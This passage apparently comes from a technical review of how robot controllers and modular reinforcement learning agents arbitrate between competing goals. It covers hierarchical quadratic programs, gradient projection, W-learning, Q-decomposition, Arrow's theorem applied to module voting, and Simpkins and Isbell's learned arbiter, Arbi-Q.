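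The usual fix is a slack variable, which measures how far the command breaks a limit. A hierarchical quadratic program uses slack to put the limits in a strict order. In *Kinematic control of redundant manipulators*, Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber (2011) extended task priority to limits this way and demonstrated it on a simulated humanoid. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation at the top level. It then minimizes the violation at the second level without increasing the first, and continues down the list. The result is lexicographic, like the threshold rule for priority orders.

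If the wall limit ranks above the truck limit, the vehicle drives at 1 metre per second, which is 1 metre per second slower than the truck limit requires. A hierarchy prevents averaging between levels but not within one. If both limits are on the same level, the program minimizes the sum of the squared violations, which gives 1.5 metres per second. This speed breaks both limits by 0.5 metres per second, and the vehicle may hit the wall and be hit by the truck.

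Escande and colleagues developed a method that handles all the levels together. For tasks with targets only, it is about ten times faster than repeated projection. It also accepts limits at any level and still runs at the usual control rate of a humanoid robot. In one of their examples, the robot reaches for a distant object while keeping its balance, and meets its vision and posture requirements only if it can.

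Steering around an obstacle is still difficult with this method. In the open case, Avoid accepts −20 and +20 but nothing between them. A set of linear limits can only describe one unbroken range, so some other component must first choose a side. If it chooses the right, the limit becomes "at least +20", and the program moves Goal's +10 to +20, the compromise. If it chooses the left, the vehicle steers at −20. In the wall case, choosing the right leaves no angle that clears both the obstacle and the wall.

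Maithani and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict second level. Their arm treats a person's head as a strict limit and the hand as a relaxable one. The program minimizes

(change to the planned motion)² + β × (violation of the hand limit)²

so a larger β protects the hand more. The weakness of this formula is that it can break the hand limit even when the arm could satisfy everything. If the planned speed is 3 and the limit is 1, the best speed is (3 + β)/(1 + β), or 1.2 when β = 9. A strict hierarchy would give 1. In 40 test runs with a real arm, approaches by the head consistently made it move away, while a slowly approaching hand could end up touching it. Maithani and colleagues consider this suitable for working together, but say that β should be higher when the arm holds a sharp tool. The head limit and the joint-speed limits remain strict, so a head that moves faster than the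 arm can retreat could still leave the program without a solution.

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, relaxed lower-ranked limits in order of importance on a four-legged robot that walked through regions with different levels of danger. The robot's behaviour was so sensitive to the remaining weights that they had to search for good values by sampling.

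In *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) put barrier functions and ordinary tasks into one hierarchy, designed for a seven-jointed arm that a person moves by a handle, for instance in rehabilitation. Collision avoidance and the joints' physical limits are strict constraints. The lower priorities are, in order, the force the person should feel at the handle, a limit on the arm's kinetic energy, and the motion of the remaining joints.

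Luo and colleagues compared their hierarchy, which ranked the force at the handle above the energy limit, with a single quadratic program. They tested both on a real robot arm, first suddenly shifting its target position by 20 centimetres and then simulating a push of up to 25 newtons. The single program changed the force at the handle to keep the energy within its limit. The hierarchy left that force exactly as designed, adjusted the spare joint motion and let the energy exceed its limit. When Luo and colleagues ranked energy above the handle, the arm stayed within the limit. Both orders worked as intended, but the designer still has to decide whether a person holding the handle gets the right feel or a slower arm. The strict limits must also be compatible from the start. Luo and colleagues suggest guiding the person away from situations where they are not, for example through a virtual-reality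 headset.

### Getting stuck at an obstacle

A robot can satisfy every limit and still get stuck, because if Goal's command points straight at an obstacle, the closest safe command may be to stand still. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this with one round obstacle. Under the initial controller, the system stopped permanently at a point on the obstacle's edge from a range of starting positions. After training, it reached the goal from every tested start. For linear controllers with this kind of safety filter, even the best possible result leaves one balance point where the system can stall, but a small disturbance is enough to dislodge it.

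Brooks's robot Allen got stuck in front of a wall in a similar way. Mengers and Brock (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise*, argue that many such standstills come from combining goals in a fixed way and can be solved without a planner. In the systems described so far, the designer sets the priority order in advance, and according to *Learning Stack-of-Tasks Management for Redundant Robots* (2025), it can't change once the robot is running. Mengers and Brock let the order change with the situation.

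The robot's model consists of linked estimates, such as the position of its hand, the position of an object and the likelihood of contact between them. Each goal is a quantity to minimize, such as the object's distance from its target. The gradient of that quantity shows which small change would alter it most, and how strongly. The controller traces each gradient back through the links, from the object to the contact to the hand to the motors. Where several gradients reach the same estimate, the controller resolves the conflict and passes on one combined gradient.

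The controller takes the largest gradient first and projects the others into its null space with N = I − vv'. It then takes the largest of what remains, and repeats this until no directions are left. Suppose the gradients at a point on a plane are (0, 5), (1, 4) and (3, 0). The controller takes the first, which is the largest. Projection reduces the second to (1, 0) and leaves the third at (3, 0), so the controller takes the third next and drops the second, although the second was originally larger than the third.

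Projection alone cannot help when two strong gradients are almost opposite, since little remains of the weaker one. The controller then explores by moving the robot at right angles to the stronger gradient, in whichever direction best continues the robot's recent motion, until the two gradients no longer oppose each other or one clearly dominates. At an obstacle, the robot follows the edge until there is a way round. The thresholds for starting and stopping exploration have hysteresis, so the robot doesn't immediately start exploring again. To prevent chattering, a gradient must exceed the leading one by a margin before it takes over, and the controller smooths the resulting command.

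### Navigation and pushing tests

Mengers and Brock first tested a simulated agent on 100 navigation problems, with five pairs of start and target positions on each of 20 maps. The agent senses the direction of the target and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Its three gradients reduce the distance to the target, the uncertainty about where the target is and the risk of collision.

| Method | Problems solved |
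|---|---|
| Changing priorities with exploration | 100% |
| Best of the six fixed orders | 94% |
| Sum of all gradients, no projection | 77% |
| Largest gradient only, no projection | 67% |
| Static potential field | 55% |
| Worst of the six fixed orders | 49% |

Even at its best setting, the static field failed at obstacles with hollows. The best fixed order came close to the full method and took much more direct paths, so changing the priorities gained little over a well-chosen order on these maps. The main advantage of changing them is that the designer doesn't need to know which order is good, since a bad fixed order solved only about half the problems.

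In a second simulation, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into a given position. From some sides, every available push moves the block further from its target, so the robot must first go round it. With some noise in the simulation, the full method solved all 100 starting positions, while the same method without projection or exploration solved none. A diffusion policy, a neural network trained on demonstrations, solved 84 percent. That comparison somewhat favours the projection method, which received the exact positions of the block's corners, while the network worked from images.

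Without noise, the full method failed in 2 percent of cases, and in 7 percent with fixed exploration thresholds, because the robot repeated the same loop of movements. Random disturbances break such loops. The diffusion policy dropped to 55 percent.

Mengers and Brock then moved the model to a real seven-jointed arm with a camera and a force sensor in its hand. The arm also had to keep the object in view, hold the pushing stick at the right height and avoid joint limits and collisions with itself. They ran 50 trials, varying the starting positions, targets, weight distributions and object shapes. In some trials, a person pushed the arm, moved the object or covered the camera.

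| Version on the real arm | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 98% (49 of 50) |
| Fixed order | 34% |
| Projection only in joint space | 12% |
| Both restrictions | 6% |

These differences are far too large to be chance. Most null-space controllers project in joint space, yet limiting projection to that space hurt performance the most. Mengers and Brock explain that by the time the gradients reach the joints, conflicts over contact, vision and the arm's own limits all look alike. Two goals that compete over the pushing stick's position should restrict only the stick's movement, not the whole arm's. The figure for a fixed order is less conclusive because they tried all six orders in navigation but don't report doing so on the real arm, where a better order might have scored higher.

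Mengers and Brock also left out a comparison with a planner on the real arm because the camera can't detect how weight is distributed inside an object, so a planner would have to predict motions it has no way of knowing. That is a fair difficulty, but a planner that kept updating its plan might still have done as well.

As with other recomputed priorities, collision avoidance is not guaranteed to come first. It has top priority only while its gradient is the largest, and the size of a gradient depends on how the designer scaled the cost. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes both its cost and its gradient 100 times larger. The controller compresses differences in size but doesn't change which gradient is largest. In the pushing simulation, success stayed between 94 and 100 percent as Mengers and Brock varied the margin, the compression and the smoothing, so those settings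 need little tuning, but the designer still has to choose costs that rank sensibly against each other.

Mengers and Brock acknowledge other limits. The robot eventually makes progress but often takes a longer path than necessary. They don't claim completeness, meaning a guarantee of finding a solution whenever one exists. An awkwardly shaped obstacle could still trap the robot. The method also works only on conflicts that are present at the same moment. In a Rubik's Cube, an early wrong move can block progress many moves later, and no gradient at the time reveals the problem.

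## How can modules that have learned values compete for control?

Mengers and Brock's controller compares gradients, which describe only the next small change. Modules can instead learn values, which are numbers that account for later consequences. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. Modular reinforcement learning gives each module its own reward and its own learned values, although they all share one body.

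### What each module learns

A value function, written Q(s, a), estimates the long-run reward that follows from taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. After each step, Q-learning moves module i's estimate for the action just taken toward

rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(s′, b)

where rᵢ is the module's own reward, s′ is the new state and the maximum is the value of the module's favourite next action.

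Splitting the learning this way can greatly reduce the experience an agent needs. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes a rabbit that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a 5 by 5 grid. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in any of 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 states. A food module needs only the positions of the rabbit and the food, and a wolf module only those of the rabbit and the wolf, so each has 25² = 625 states. Adding a second wolf would multiply the single learner's states by 25, to 390,625, but the modular agent would need only one more module with 625 states.

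The values are also useful for arbitration. A module that has learned Q-values rates every action, so the differences between its ratings measure how much it would lose if another action were taken instead of its first choice. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that learning produces these numbers automatically, whereas designers of earlier schemes had tuned similar strengths by hand.

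### Three ways to compare the values

Suppose that Goal and Avoid have learned the values in the steering example. The simplest rule gives control to the module with the highest single value:

choose the a that maximizes maxᵢ Qᵢ(a)

In the open case, Goal's highest value is 1.0, at an angle of +10, and Avoid's is 0.9, at −20. Goal wins and steers the vehicle into the obstacle. Avoid's value of −1 for +10 has no effect because the rule compares only the modules' highest values.

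A second rule compares losses. If aᵢ is module i's favourite action and module k is in control, then module i loses

Wᵢ = Qᵢ(aᵢ) − Qᵢ(aₖ)

With Avoid in control, Goal gets −0.5 instead of 1.0, a loss of 1.5. With Goal in control, Avoid gets −1 instead of 0.9, a loss of 1.9. Avoid would lose more, so it wins and the vehicle steers at −20. Humphrys's W-learning is based on this idea of giving control to the module that would lose the most without it.

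The third rule, known as greatest mass, adds the values:

choose the a that maximizes Σᵢ Qᵢ(a)

The sums equal the vote totals with equal weights, so the compromise at +20 wins with 1.3.

The loss rule misses the compromise because it considers only each module's highest-valued action. Humphrys also proposed a version that considers every action and picks the one that minimizes the largest loss to any module. At +20, Goal and Avoid each lose 0.3, while at every other angle one of them loses at least 1.0.

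| Rule | Open case | Wall case |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single value | +10, hits the obstacle | +10, hits the obstacle |
| Largest loss if overruled | −20 | −20 |
| Largest summed value | +20 | −20 |
| Smallest worst loss, all angles | +20 | −10 |

Giving Avoid larger rewards does not always repair the first rule. Raising them by a fifth would lift its best value to 1.08 and give it control, but larger rewards raise a module's values in every state, and Humphrys gives an example in which that cannot work. In one state, module A values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and module B values them at 0 and 0.9. The second action is better for the pair, but A wins and takes the first. In another state the roles are reversed. B would win the first state only if its values grew by more than 22 percent, and would lose the second only if they shrank by more than 18 percent. The loss rule chooses the second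 action in both states without any adjustment.

### How W-learning finds the losses

If modules have different sets of actions, a module may have no Q-value for the action that another one takes. W-learning therefore estimates losses from experience. Each module keeps a number Wᵢ(s) for each state, and the module with the highest W takes control. Every other module then compares what it expected from its own favourite action with what followed from the leader's, and moves Wᵢ(s) toward

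Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max_b Qᵢ(s′, b))

In the open case, suppose that both W-values start at zero and Goal happens to lead. The vehicle steers at +10, and Avoid's W rises to 1.9. The next time the vehicle is in this state, Avoid leads and steers at −20. Goal's W rises to 1.5, which is still below 1.9, so Avoid stays in control. A real vehicle would have to hit the obstacle at least once to settle the conflict this way.

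The leader's own W stays fixed. If the leader updated it too, it would fall toward zero, since a leader loses nothing when its own action is taken. Another module would soon overtake it, then fall in turn, and control would pass back and forth forever. But if one unusually bad outcome pushes a module into the lead, a fixed W leaves its estimate uncorrected. Humphrys therefore chooses leaders partly at random at first, with better odds for higher W-values, and reduces the randomness as the estimates improve.

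With three or more modules, the winner can depend on which one led first. Suppose module 1 loses 3 when module 2 leads, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 leads, and all other losses are zero. If module 2 leads first, module 1 overtakes it with a W of 3 and stays in front. If module 3 leads first, module 2 overtakes it with a W of 9 and stays in front, because module 1's W can only reach 3.

Learned losses also make an agent persist as it gets close to a goal. Suppose a thirsty agent can reach water, worth 1, in one step. A one-step delay reduces that value to γ, so the water module's W is 1 − γ. If the water is two steps away, the same delay reduces the value from γ to γ², so W is γ − γ², which is smaller. With γ = 0.6, as in Humphrys's experiments, W rises from 0.24 to 0.4 as the agent approaches the water. This should reduce chattering without a separate rule.

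### Humphrys's two simulated worlds

Humphrys first tested W-learning on a simulated ant that carries food to a nest and avoids predators. One module received a reward for picking up food, one for reaching the nest and one for escaping a predator. The ant foraged, although no module had that task. Once the ant was carrying food, the food module's W-values fell below zero, meaning that this module did better when another was in control. The food module couldn't sense the nest, and it could earn its next reward only after the nest module had taken the ant home.

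The size of each reward determined how often its module won. In a good foraging ant, the predator module's reward was 0.17 and it controlled 16 percent of the states. In an ant that was good at avoiding predators, the same module's reward was 1.23 and it controlled 49 percent. With W-learning, the designer therefore still has to set the strength of each module.

The second, harder world was a simulated house where a robot had to vacuum dirt, return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag, put out fires, follow strangers and stay out of the family's way. It sensed the direction of nearby objects but not their distance, and the layout of the house changed between runs. The robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire, for example, and 1 for picking up dirt, and it lost 1 point for getting in the family's way.

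| Method | Best score per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One Q-learner for everything | 6.285 |
| Hand-written priority order | 8.612 |
| W-learning, each module with its own senses | 13.446 |
| Learned switch between Q-learning modules | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full state | 14.871 |
| Highest single value | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The best of Humphrys's hand-written programs dealt with fires first, then people, then a full bag and finally dirt. The learned methods that divided the task among modules scored at least 50% higher. They interleaved the goals in ways that a strict order did not allow.

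The single learner came last because it needed neural networks to cover 1.2 million states, and the networks learned only a crude policy. With an exact table, unlimited experience and senses that fully described the situation, no method could have beaten it.

Basic W-learning performed worse because each module sensed only part of the state. The fire module could not sense dirt, so it had one W-value for all situations with smoke in a given direction, whether or not the dirt module would have moved the same way. Basing the W-values on the full state helped a little. But Humphrys trained this version with randomly chosen leaders, so each W-value estimated a module's average loss under all the other modules rather than its loss under the module that would actually win.

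Negotiated W-learning avoids both problems. The robot's modules all use the same nine actions, so each can use its own Q-values to look up how much it would lose from another module's action. At every step, a random module leads first. The module that would lose the most from the leader's action takes over if its loss exceeds the leader's W, and this repeats until no module can take over. With eight modules, this could take nine rounds, but the average was 2.3. The method needed 1,440 stored values, compared with about 9.6 million for a full-state version with tables.

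These results are good evidence for dividing the task among modules, but weaker evidence about which rule is best. For the highest-value rule and each form of W-learning, a genetic algorithm searched for the module rewards that gave the highest score. The single learner and the learned switch had no such search, and the switch controlled five modules instead of eight. Humphrys also thought the highest-value rule did well because modules in this house seldom needed to make small detours for one another. He didn't test greatest mass or the smallest-worst-loss rule, the latter of which he expected to do better still.

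Humphrys did argue against greatest mass when there are many modules. Suppose one module values two actions at 10 and 0, and six others value them at 3 and 5. The sums are 28 and 30, so the second action wins. The six gain 2 each, but the first module loses 10, possibly for good if the opportunity doesn't return. Under the loss rule, the first module would win easily. Humphrys acknowledged that the opposite can happen, where one module gets its way and several others lose as much as it gains. He thought such cases would be rare, since a crisis for one module is usually an ordinary moment for the rest. How rare they are depends on the world, and the house experiments did not measure it.

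### The illusion of control

Greatest mass has another problem, which occurs even with two modules. Q-learning calculates a module's values as if that module will choose every later action, but in a shared body other modules often choose instead. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed that adding such values leads to poor behaviour overall. The mistaken assumption has become known as the illusion of control.

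For example, suppose an agent has food one step to its left and water one step to its right. Each is worth 1 to its own module, the run ends when the agent reaches either, and the discount factor is 0.9. The food module assigns only a slightly lower value to standing still than to going left, because the agent can still go left at the next step. The water module likewise assigns only a slightly lower value to standing still than to going right.

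| Action | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The agent stays where it is. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it stays again, and it never eats or drinks. In this example, the agent gets stuck whenever γ is above 0.5. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the attractor phenomenon.

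The other two rules would avoid this problem, because they choose only among proposed actions and neither module proposes staying. But the illusion can also cause W-learning to fail. With γ = 0.9, when the agent is one step from water, the water module has a W of 0.1, because its values are calculated as if losing would delay the drink by only one step. If another module wins every step with a W of 0.2 and keeps the agent nearby, the agent never drinks, and the water module loses the whole reward even though its W never rises above 0.1.

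### Learning from what the agent actually does

On-policy learning removes the illusion. Sarsa, the standard method, replaces the module's favourite next action with the action a′ that the whole agent actually takes next. It moves the estimate toward

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)

In the food and water example, while the agent stands still, every update moves each module's value for staying toward 0.9 times its current value. If the updates move it all the way to that target, six of them lower it from 0.9 to 0.48. The sum for staying is then 0.96, below the 1 for going left or right, so the agent moves. If the agent settles on going left, the food module's value for staying returns to 0.9, but the water module's drops to 0 because the agent's next step would not be toward the water. The sum for staying is then 0.9, which is still below 1.

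Russell and Zimdars built their method, Q-decomposition, on this. Each module runs Sarsa on its own reward and sends its values for all actions to an arbiter, which picks the action with the largest sum. They showed that this produces the best possible policy for the agent as a whole. The reason is that the updates also add up:

Σᵢ [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)] = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the total reward and Q is the sum of the modules' values. The right-hand side is the Sarsa update for a single learner with the total reward, so the modules together learn what that learner would have learned. Q-learning breaks the equality because each module takes its own maximum. The sum of those maxima can exceed the value of any single action, as it did when each module's value was calculated as if that module would choose the next action.

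The result depends on several assumptions. The agent's true objective must be the sum of the modules' rewards, so the rewards need comparable scales, and every module must use the same discount factor. The agent must also try every action often enough to learn its value.

The accuracy of a module's values also depends on what the module can observe. Under Sarsa, those values depend on what the other modules will make the agent do. Whether the rabbit heads for its food depends on where the wolf is, but the food module's 625 states don't include the wolf's position, so its values can only average over the possible positions. Including the wolf's position would make the values exact, but would bring the module back to 15,625 states. Russell and Zimdars found that modules can use much smaller state spaces in some cases, but the guarantee doesn't extend to every simplification.

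In *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, Sprague and Ballard (2003) describe their algorithm, GM-Sarsa (GM stands for "greatest mass"), as a way of finding approximate solutions. According to Simpkins and Isbell, the two methods are equivalent, and GM-Sarsa beat a single learner on the rabbit's problem. GM-Sarsa probably did better because its smaller tables fill up sooner. In theory, a single learner with unlimited experience should do at least as well.

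On-policy learning makes modules harder to reuse. A module trained by Q-learning learns values for its own task, and these remain correct when the designer adds another module. Humphrys could therefore learn the Q-values once and relearn only the W-values for each new combination. Sarsa values depend on how the whole set of modules behaves. Adding a module changes that behaviour, so the old modules have to keep learning.

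A plain sum of the modules' values, like a vote, cannot express a strict priority. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* transforms the tasks first, so that an agent can add their values and still respect a priority order. This method combines the reuse of learned modules with the threshold rules that designers apply to priority orders.

*A Hierarchical Modular Architecture for Embodied Cognition* (Ballard, Kit and colleagues, 2013) drops the assumption that each module receives its own reward. In its model of human behaviour, a walker might have one module for picking up litter and another for avoiding obstacles, with about four modules active at a time. The walker receives only a total reward, and each module has to estimate its share. It can do this by comparing totals, because the active modules change as the walker moves. If the litter and obstacle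 modules together bring a reward of 5 and the obstacle module alone brings 1, the litter module accounts for 4. If the same modules were always active together, the totals would give much less information about each one's share.

### Weighing modules by their reliability

So far, the rules have taken each module's values at face value. A module may have little experience of a situation, though, and an overestimate can win control for exactly the wrong module. Ring and Schaul, in *Q-error as a Selection Mechanism in Modular Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, had each module also predict its own error. The module's score for an action is

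score = estimated value − predicted error

and the module with the highest score usually takes control, apart from occasional random choices. The subtraction makes the scores cautious. If a module underestimates an action it knows little about, a better-informed module can still win, but an overestimate would block that module.

Ring and Schaul's modules all pursue the same goal, and each is too simple to reach it alone. After a module acts, the update to its value uses the best score of any module in the next state. A module can earn credit for bringing the agent to a state where another module takes over, even if it never receives a reward itself. This also avoids the illusion of control, because the update allows for another module taking control next.

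In Ring and Schaul's first test, the agent had to move one way if the two digits it observed were the same and the other way if they differed. A single module could not learn this because it could only weight the digits and add them up. Two modules learned it quickly, and sixteen learned it even faster. In the second test, the agent moved a small window over a random black-and-white image to find any of five rewarding positions. Rewards came closer to the theoretical maximum as Ring and Schaul added modules. They could not design a perfect solution by hand with fewer than eight. Both tasks were small, but in the second the modules divided up the image without instructions about which module should cover which part.

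Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, combine two learners according to how reliable each one is. Their simulated agents search for a hidden target among obstacles, partly without satellite positioning. One learner relies on past rewards, so it computes quickly but learns slowly. The other plans with a learned model of how actions change the agent's situation, which takes more computation and fails if the model is wrong. An arbiter estimates the first learner's reliability from its errors in predicting reward and the second's from its errors in predicting the next state, then gives more weight to the values from the more reliable one. A third component adds a bias toward or away from places with particular radio signals. The complete system learned faster than standard reinforcement learning and spent less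 time in areas of high uncertainty. Other systems learn the weights directly, as in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026), where control became more selective during training.

Blending by reliability makes sense for Shan and colleagues' two learners because both estimate the same long-run reward, so the more accurate one should get more weight. Goal and Avoid, however, estimate different things. If Goal's predicted error is 0.3 for every angle and Avoid's is 0.1, their best scores in the open case are 0.7 and 0.8, and Avoid wins. With more training, Goal's error might also fall to 0.1, which would raise its best score to 0.9. Goal would then win and steer into the obstacle, because its values accurately predict progress toward the destination but contain no information about collisions.

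## Is there a fair rule for modules designed separately?

Comparing Goal's best score with Avoid's, or adding their values, makes sense only if both modules use the same unit. Each module's rewards are on a reward scale, an arbitrary unit that its designer chose. If Goal's designer multiplies every reward by ten, Goal's learned values also grow tenfold. Goal still ranks the actions in the same order and would drive exactly as before if it were alone. But the sums change:

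| Steering angle (degrees) | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, multiplied by ten | −5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum, open case | −4.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 7.6 |
| Sum, wall case | −4.1 | 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The summed value now picks +10 in both cases, and the vehicle hits the obstacle. Any factor above about 5.3 in the open case, or 1.3 in the wall case, would have the same effect. W-learning's loss rule also fails, because Goal's loss when Avoid is in control rises from 1.5 to 15, while Avoid's loss when Goal is in control stays at 1.9. A priority order gives the same answer as before.

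Simpkins and Isbell note that in earlier work on modular reinforcement learning, a single team always wrote all the modules, with comparable reward scales. The scales may not be comparable when a designer reuses a module from another project, and such reuse is a main reason for having modules.

### Five conditions that no rule can meet together

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no rule can give designers everything they would want. They treated the modules as a society that must choose one action together, and applied a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. With three or more actions, every arbitration rule breaks at least one of these conditions:

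| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules, whatever their values | Majority votes on pairs of actions |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers A to B, the rule ranks A above B | Always drive straight ahead |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The rule's ranking of A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B | Rescale each module's values to run from 0 to 1, then add |
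| Scale invariance | Rescaling one module's values changes nothing | Add the values |
| Non-dictatorship | No module gets its way whatever the others prefer | A strict priority order |

Each rule in the last column meets the other four conditions, so any four of them are compatible.

Majority voting can fail because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose one module ranks left above straight above right, another ranks straight above right above left, and a third ranks right above left above straight. Two of the three rank left above straight, two rank straight above right, and two rank right above left. Whichever direction the agent takes, two of the three modules rank another direction higher.

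Arrow's independence condition restricts the rule that combines the modules' preferences, as Roberts (2006) sets out in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, but it is easy to misread as a condition on each module. Simpkins and Isbell describe it that way, requiring that a module's preference between A and B not depend on whether C is available. Even if every module meets that requirement, the rule can still let C affect the choice between A and B.

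Rescaling has this fault. Suppose the agent rescales each module's values so that the module's worst action gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds the rescaled values. Multiplying Goal's values by ten no longer changes the choice, and in the open case the vehicle steers at +20. Now suppose the vehicle has a sixth steering angle, −30, which leads down an embankment. Avoid assigns it −10 and Goal assigns it −0.5.

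| Steering angle (degrees) | −30 | −20 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with five angles | – | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Total with six angles | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

The vehicle now steers at +10 and hits the obstacle. Neither module's assessment of +10 or +20 has changed, and neither favors −30. But the embankment widens Avoid's range so much that hitting the obstacle scores 0.83 and missing it scores 0.97, a difference too small to outweigh Goal's preference.

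### Why learned values do not escape the theorem

An example with two modules and three actions shows how the conditions produce a dictator. Suppose Goal ranks A above B above C, and Avoid ranks B above C above A. Both rank B above C, so by unanimity the rule does too. If the rule also ranks A above C, it follows Goal over Avoid on that pair. If it doesn't, it ranks C at least as high as A and therefore B above A, so it follows Avoid over Goal on A and B. By independence, the rule follows the same module on that pair whenever the two disagree about it in the same way, however they rank other actions. Similar steps extend this result to every pair, which makes that module a dictator.

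Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, but learned values contain more than a ranking. They also show that Goal gains more by moving from 0 to +10 than from +20 to +10. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't help, and Roberts explains why. If each module's unit and zero point are arbitrary, the size of a single difference means nothing, and only comparisons between differences are meaningful. Comparing two different gains takes at least three actions. Independence forbids the rule from considering a third action when it ranks two, so the rule can use only each module's preference between those two, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

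Although the agent needs only one action, dropping the requirement for a complete ranking helps little. In *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, Doyle and Wellman (1991) considered rules that select only a winner and concluded that this change would not significantly affect the results.

Multiplying the two modules' values instead of adding them would free designers from agreeing on a unit, but they would still have to agree on what zero means. Suppose −1 meant the worst possible outcome for both modules, and the agent measured every value from there. In the open case, +20 would win with 1.7 × 1.6 = 2.72. Making Goal's unit ten times smaller would multiply every product by ten and leave the order unchanged. But adding 10 to all of Goal's values would make −20 win, with 19.95 against 18.72 for +20. The zero is as arbitrary as the unit, because in a task that never ends,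 adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how a module behaves alone.

### Which condition can a designer give up?

Of Arrow's five conditions, unanimity is the hardest to give up, since it is difficult to justify an action when every module prefers the same alternative to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports that some critics think no procedure should have to satisfy all five.

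A designer can give up universality by restricting the modules. If every module's ratings rose to a single peak and fell away on both sides, majority votes on pairs could not form a cycle. Goal's ratings fit this pattern, but Avoid's do not, because an obstacle straight ahead usually makes it rate both ends of the menu above the middle. Doyle and Wellman found that restricting the form of preferences may achieve little. They studied default reasoning, in which a program draws plausible conclusions from incomplete information and several criteria may favour different conclusions. Six very simple default rules could produce all six possible orderings of three alternatives, which is enough for Arrow's theorem to apply.

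Giving up independence allows rescaling but causes the problem already seen with the embankment. Doyle and Wellman add that rules without independence are open to strategic voting, in which a participant does better by misstating its preferences. In an agent, the misstatement would come from a designer, who can adjust the ratings of a module that keeps losing until it wins.

Giving up scale invariance means requiring a common unit. Roberts lists the rules that then become possible. If the modules' gains and losses are comparable, the only rules that meet the remaining conditions are weighted sums, with equal weights if all modules are treated alike. If only levels are comparable (module 1 is worse off here than module 2 is there), equal treatment and a mild concern for the worst-off module lead to choosing the action whose lowest value is highest. DAMN's voting uses the first rule, and Yen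 and Pfluger's fuzzy controller uses the second. Both rules assume comparability, which the designer has to ensure. DAMN requires votes between −1 and 1, but that limit doesn't ensure that two designers mean the same thing by a vote of 0.7.

The remaining choice is to accept a dictator, as a strict priority order does. Doyle and Wellman concluded that, within their framework, designers should not expect to improve much on rigid priority. This helps explain why priority orders remain common despite their drawbacks, since a designer can use one without knowing anything about the modules' units. But Doyle and Wellman wanted general rules of combination because nobody can foresee every conflict in a large system, and they saw that a sovereign authority removes the reason for keeping the criteria separate.

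### An arbiter with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", a special module that decides for the agent as a whole, but did not say how it should decide. Simpkins and Isbell's Arbi-Q has it learn. The arbiter is another reinforcement learner, with a reward of its own, and its actions are the modules. At each step:

1. The arbiter picks a module, usually the one with the highest learned value in this state and occasionally a random one.
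2. That module picks an action, usually its favourite, and the agent carries it out.
3. The arbiter receives its own reward and updates its value for having picked that module in that state.
4. Every module receives its own reward and updates its value for the action.

The arbiter never reads the modules' values, so the units of those values cannot affect its choice. In an example from Simpkins's *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (2017), a rabbit has a wolf on its right and food just beyond the wolf.

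| Move | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum with food rewards × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 7.15 |

Simpkins prints 0.72 instead of 0.62, but the outcome is the same. When the two modules' rewards are on comparable scales, the rabbit moves left and survives. After the food rewards are rescaled, following the sum moves the rabbit into the wolf. Arbi-Q's arbiter values choosing the food module at 0.5 and the wolf module at 0.95, whatever the scale of the food rewards, so the rabbit still moves left.

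In the full test, the food module received 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one. The wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every safe step. The arbiter received 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. Simpkins and Isbell then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if someone swapped in a module from another project. Greatest mass, which adds the modules' values, settled at a lower score than before, but Arbi-Q's score did not fall. Arbi-Q also learned equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning.

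The comparison slightly favored Arbi-Q, because Simpkins and Isbell judged both methods by the arbiter's own reward, which only Arbi-Q had trained on. Even so, when the scales matched, Arbi-Q scored only about the same as greatest mass.

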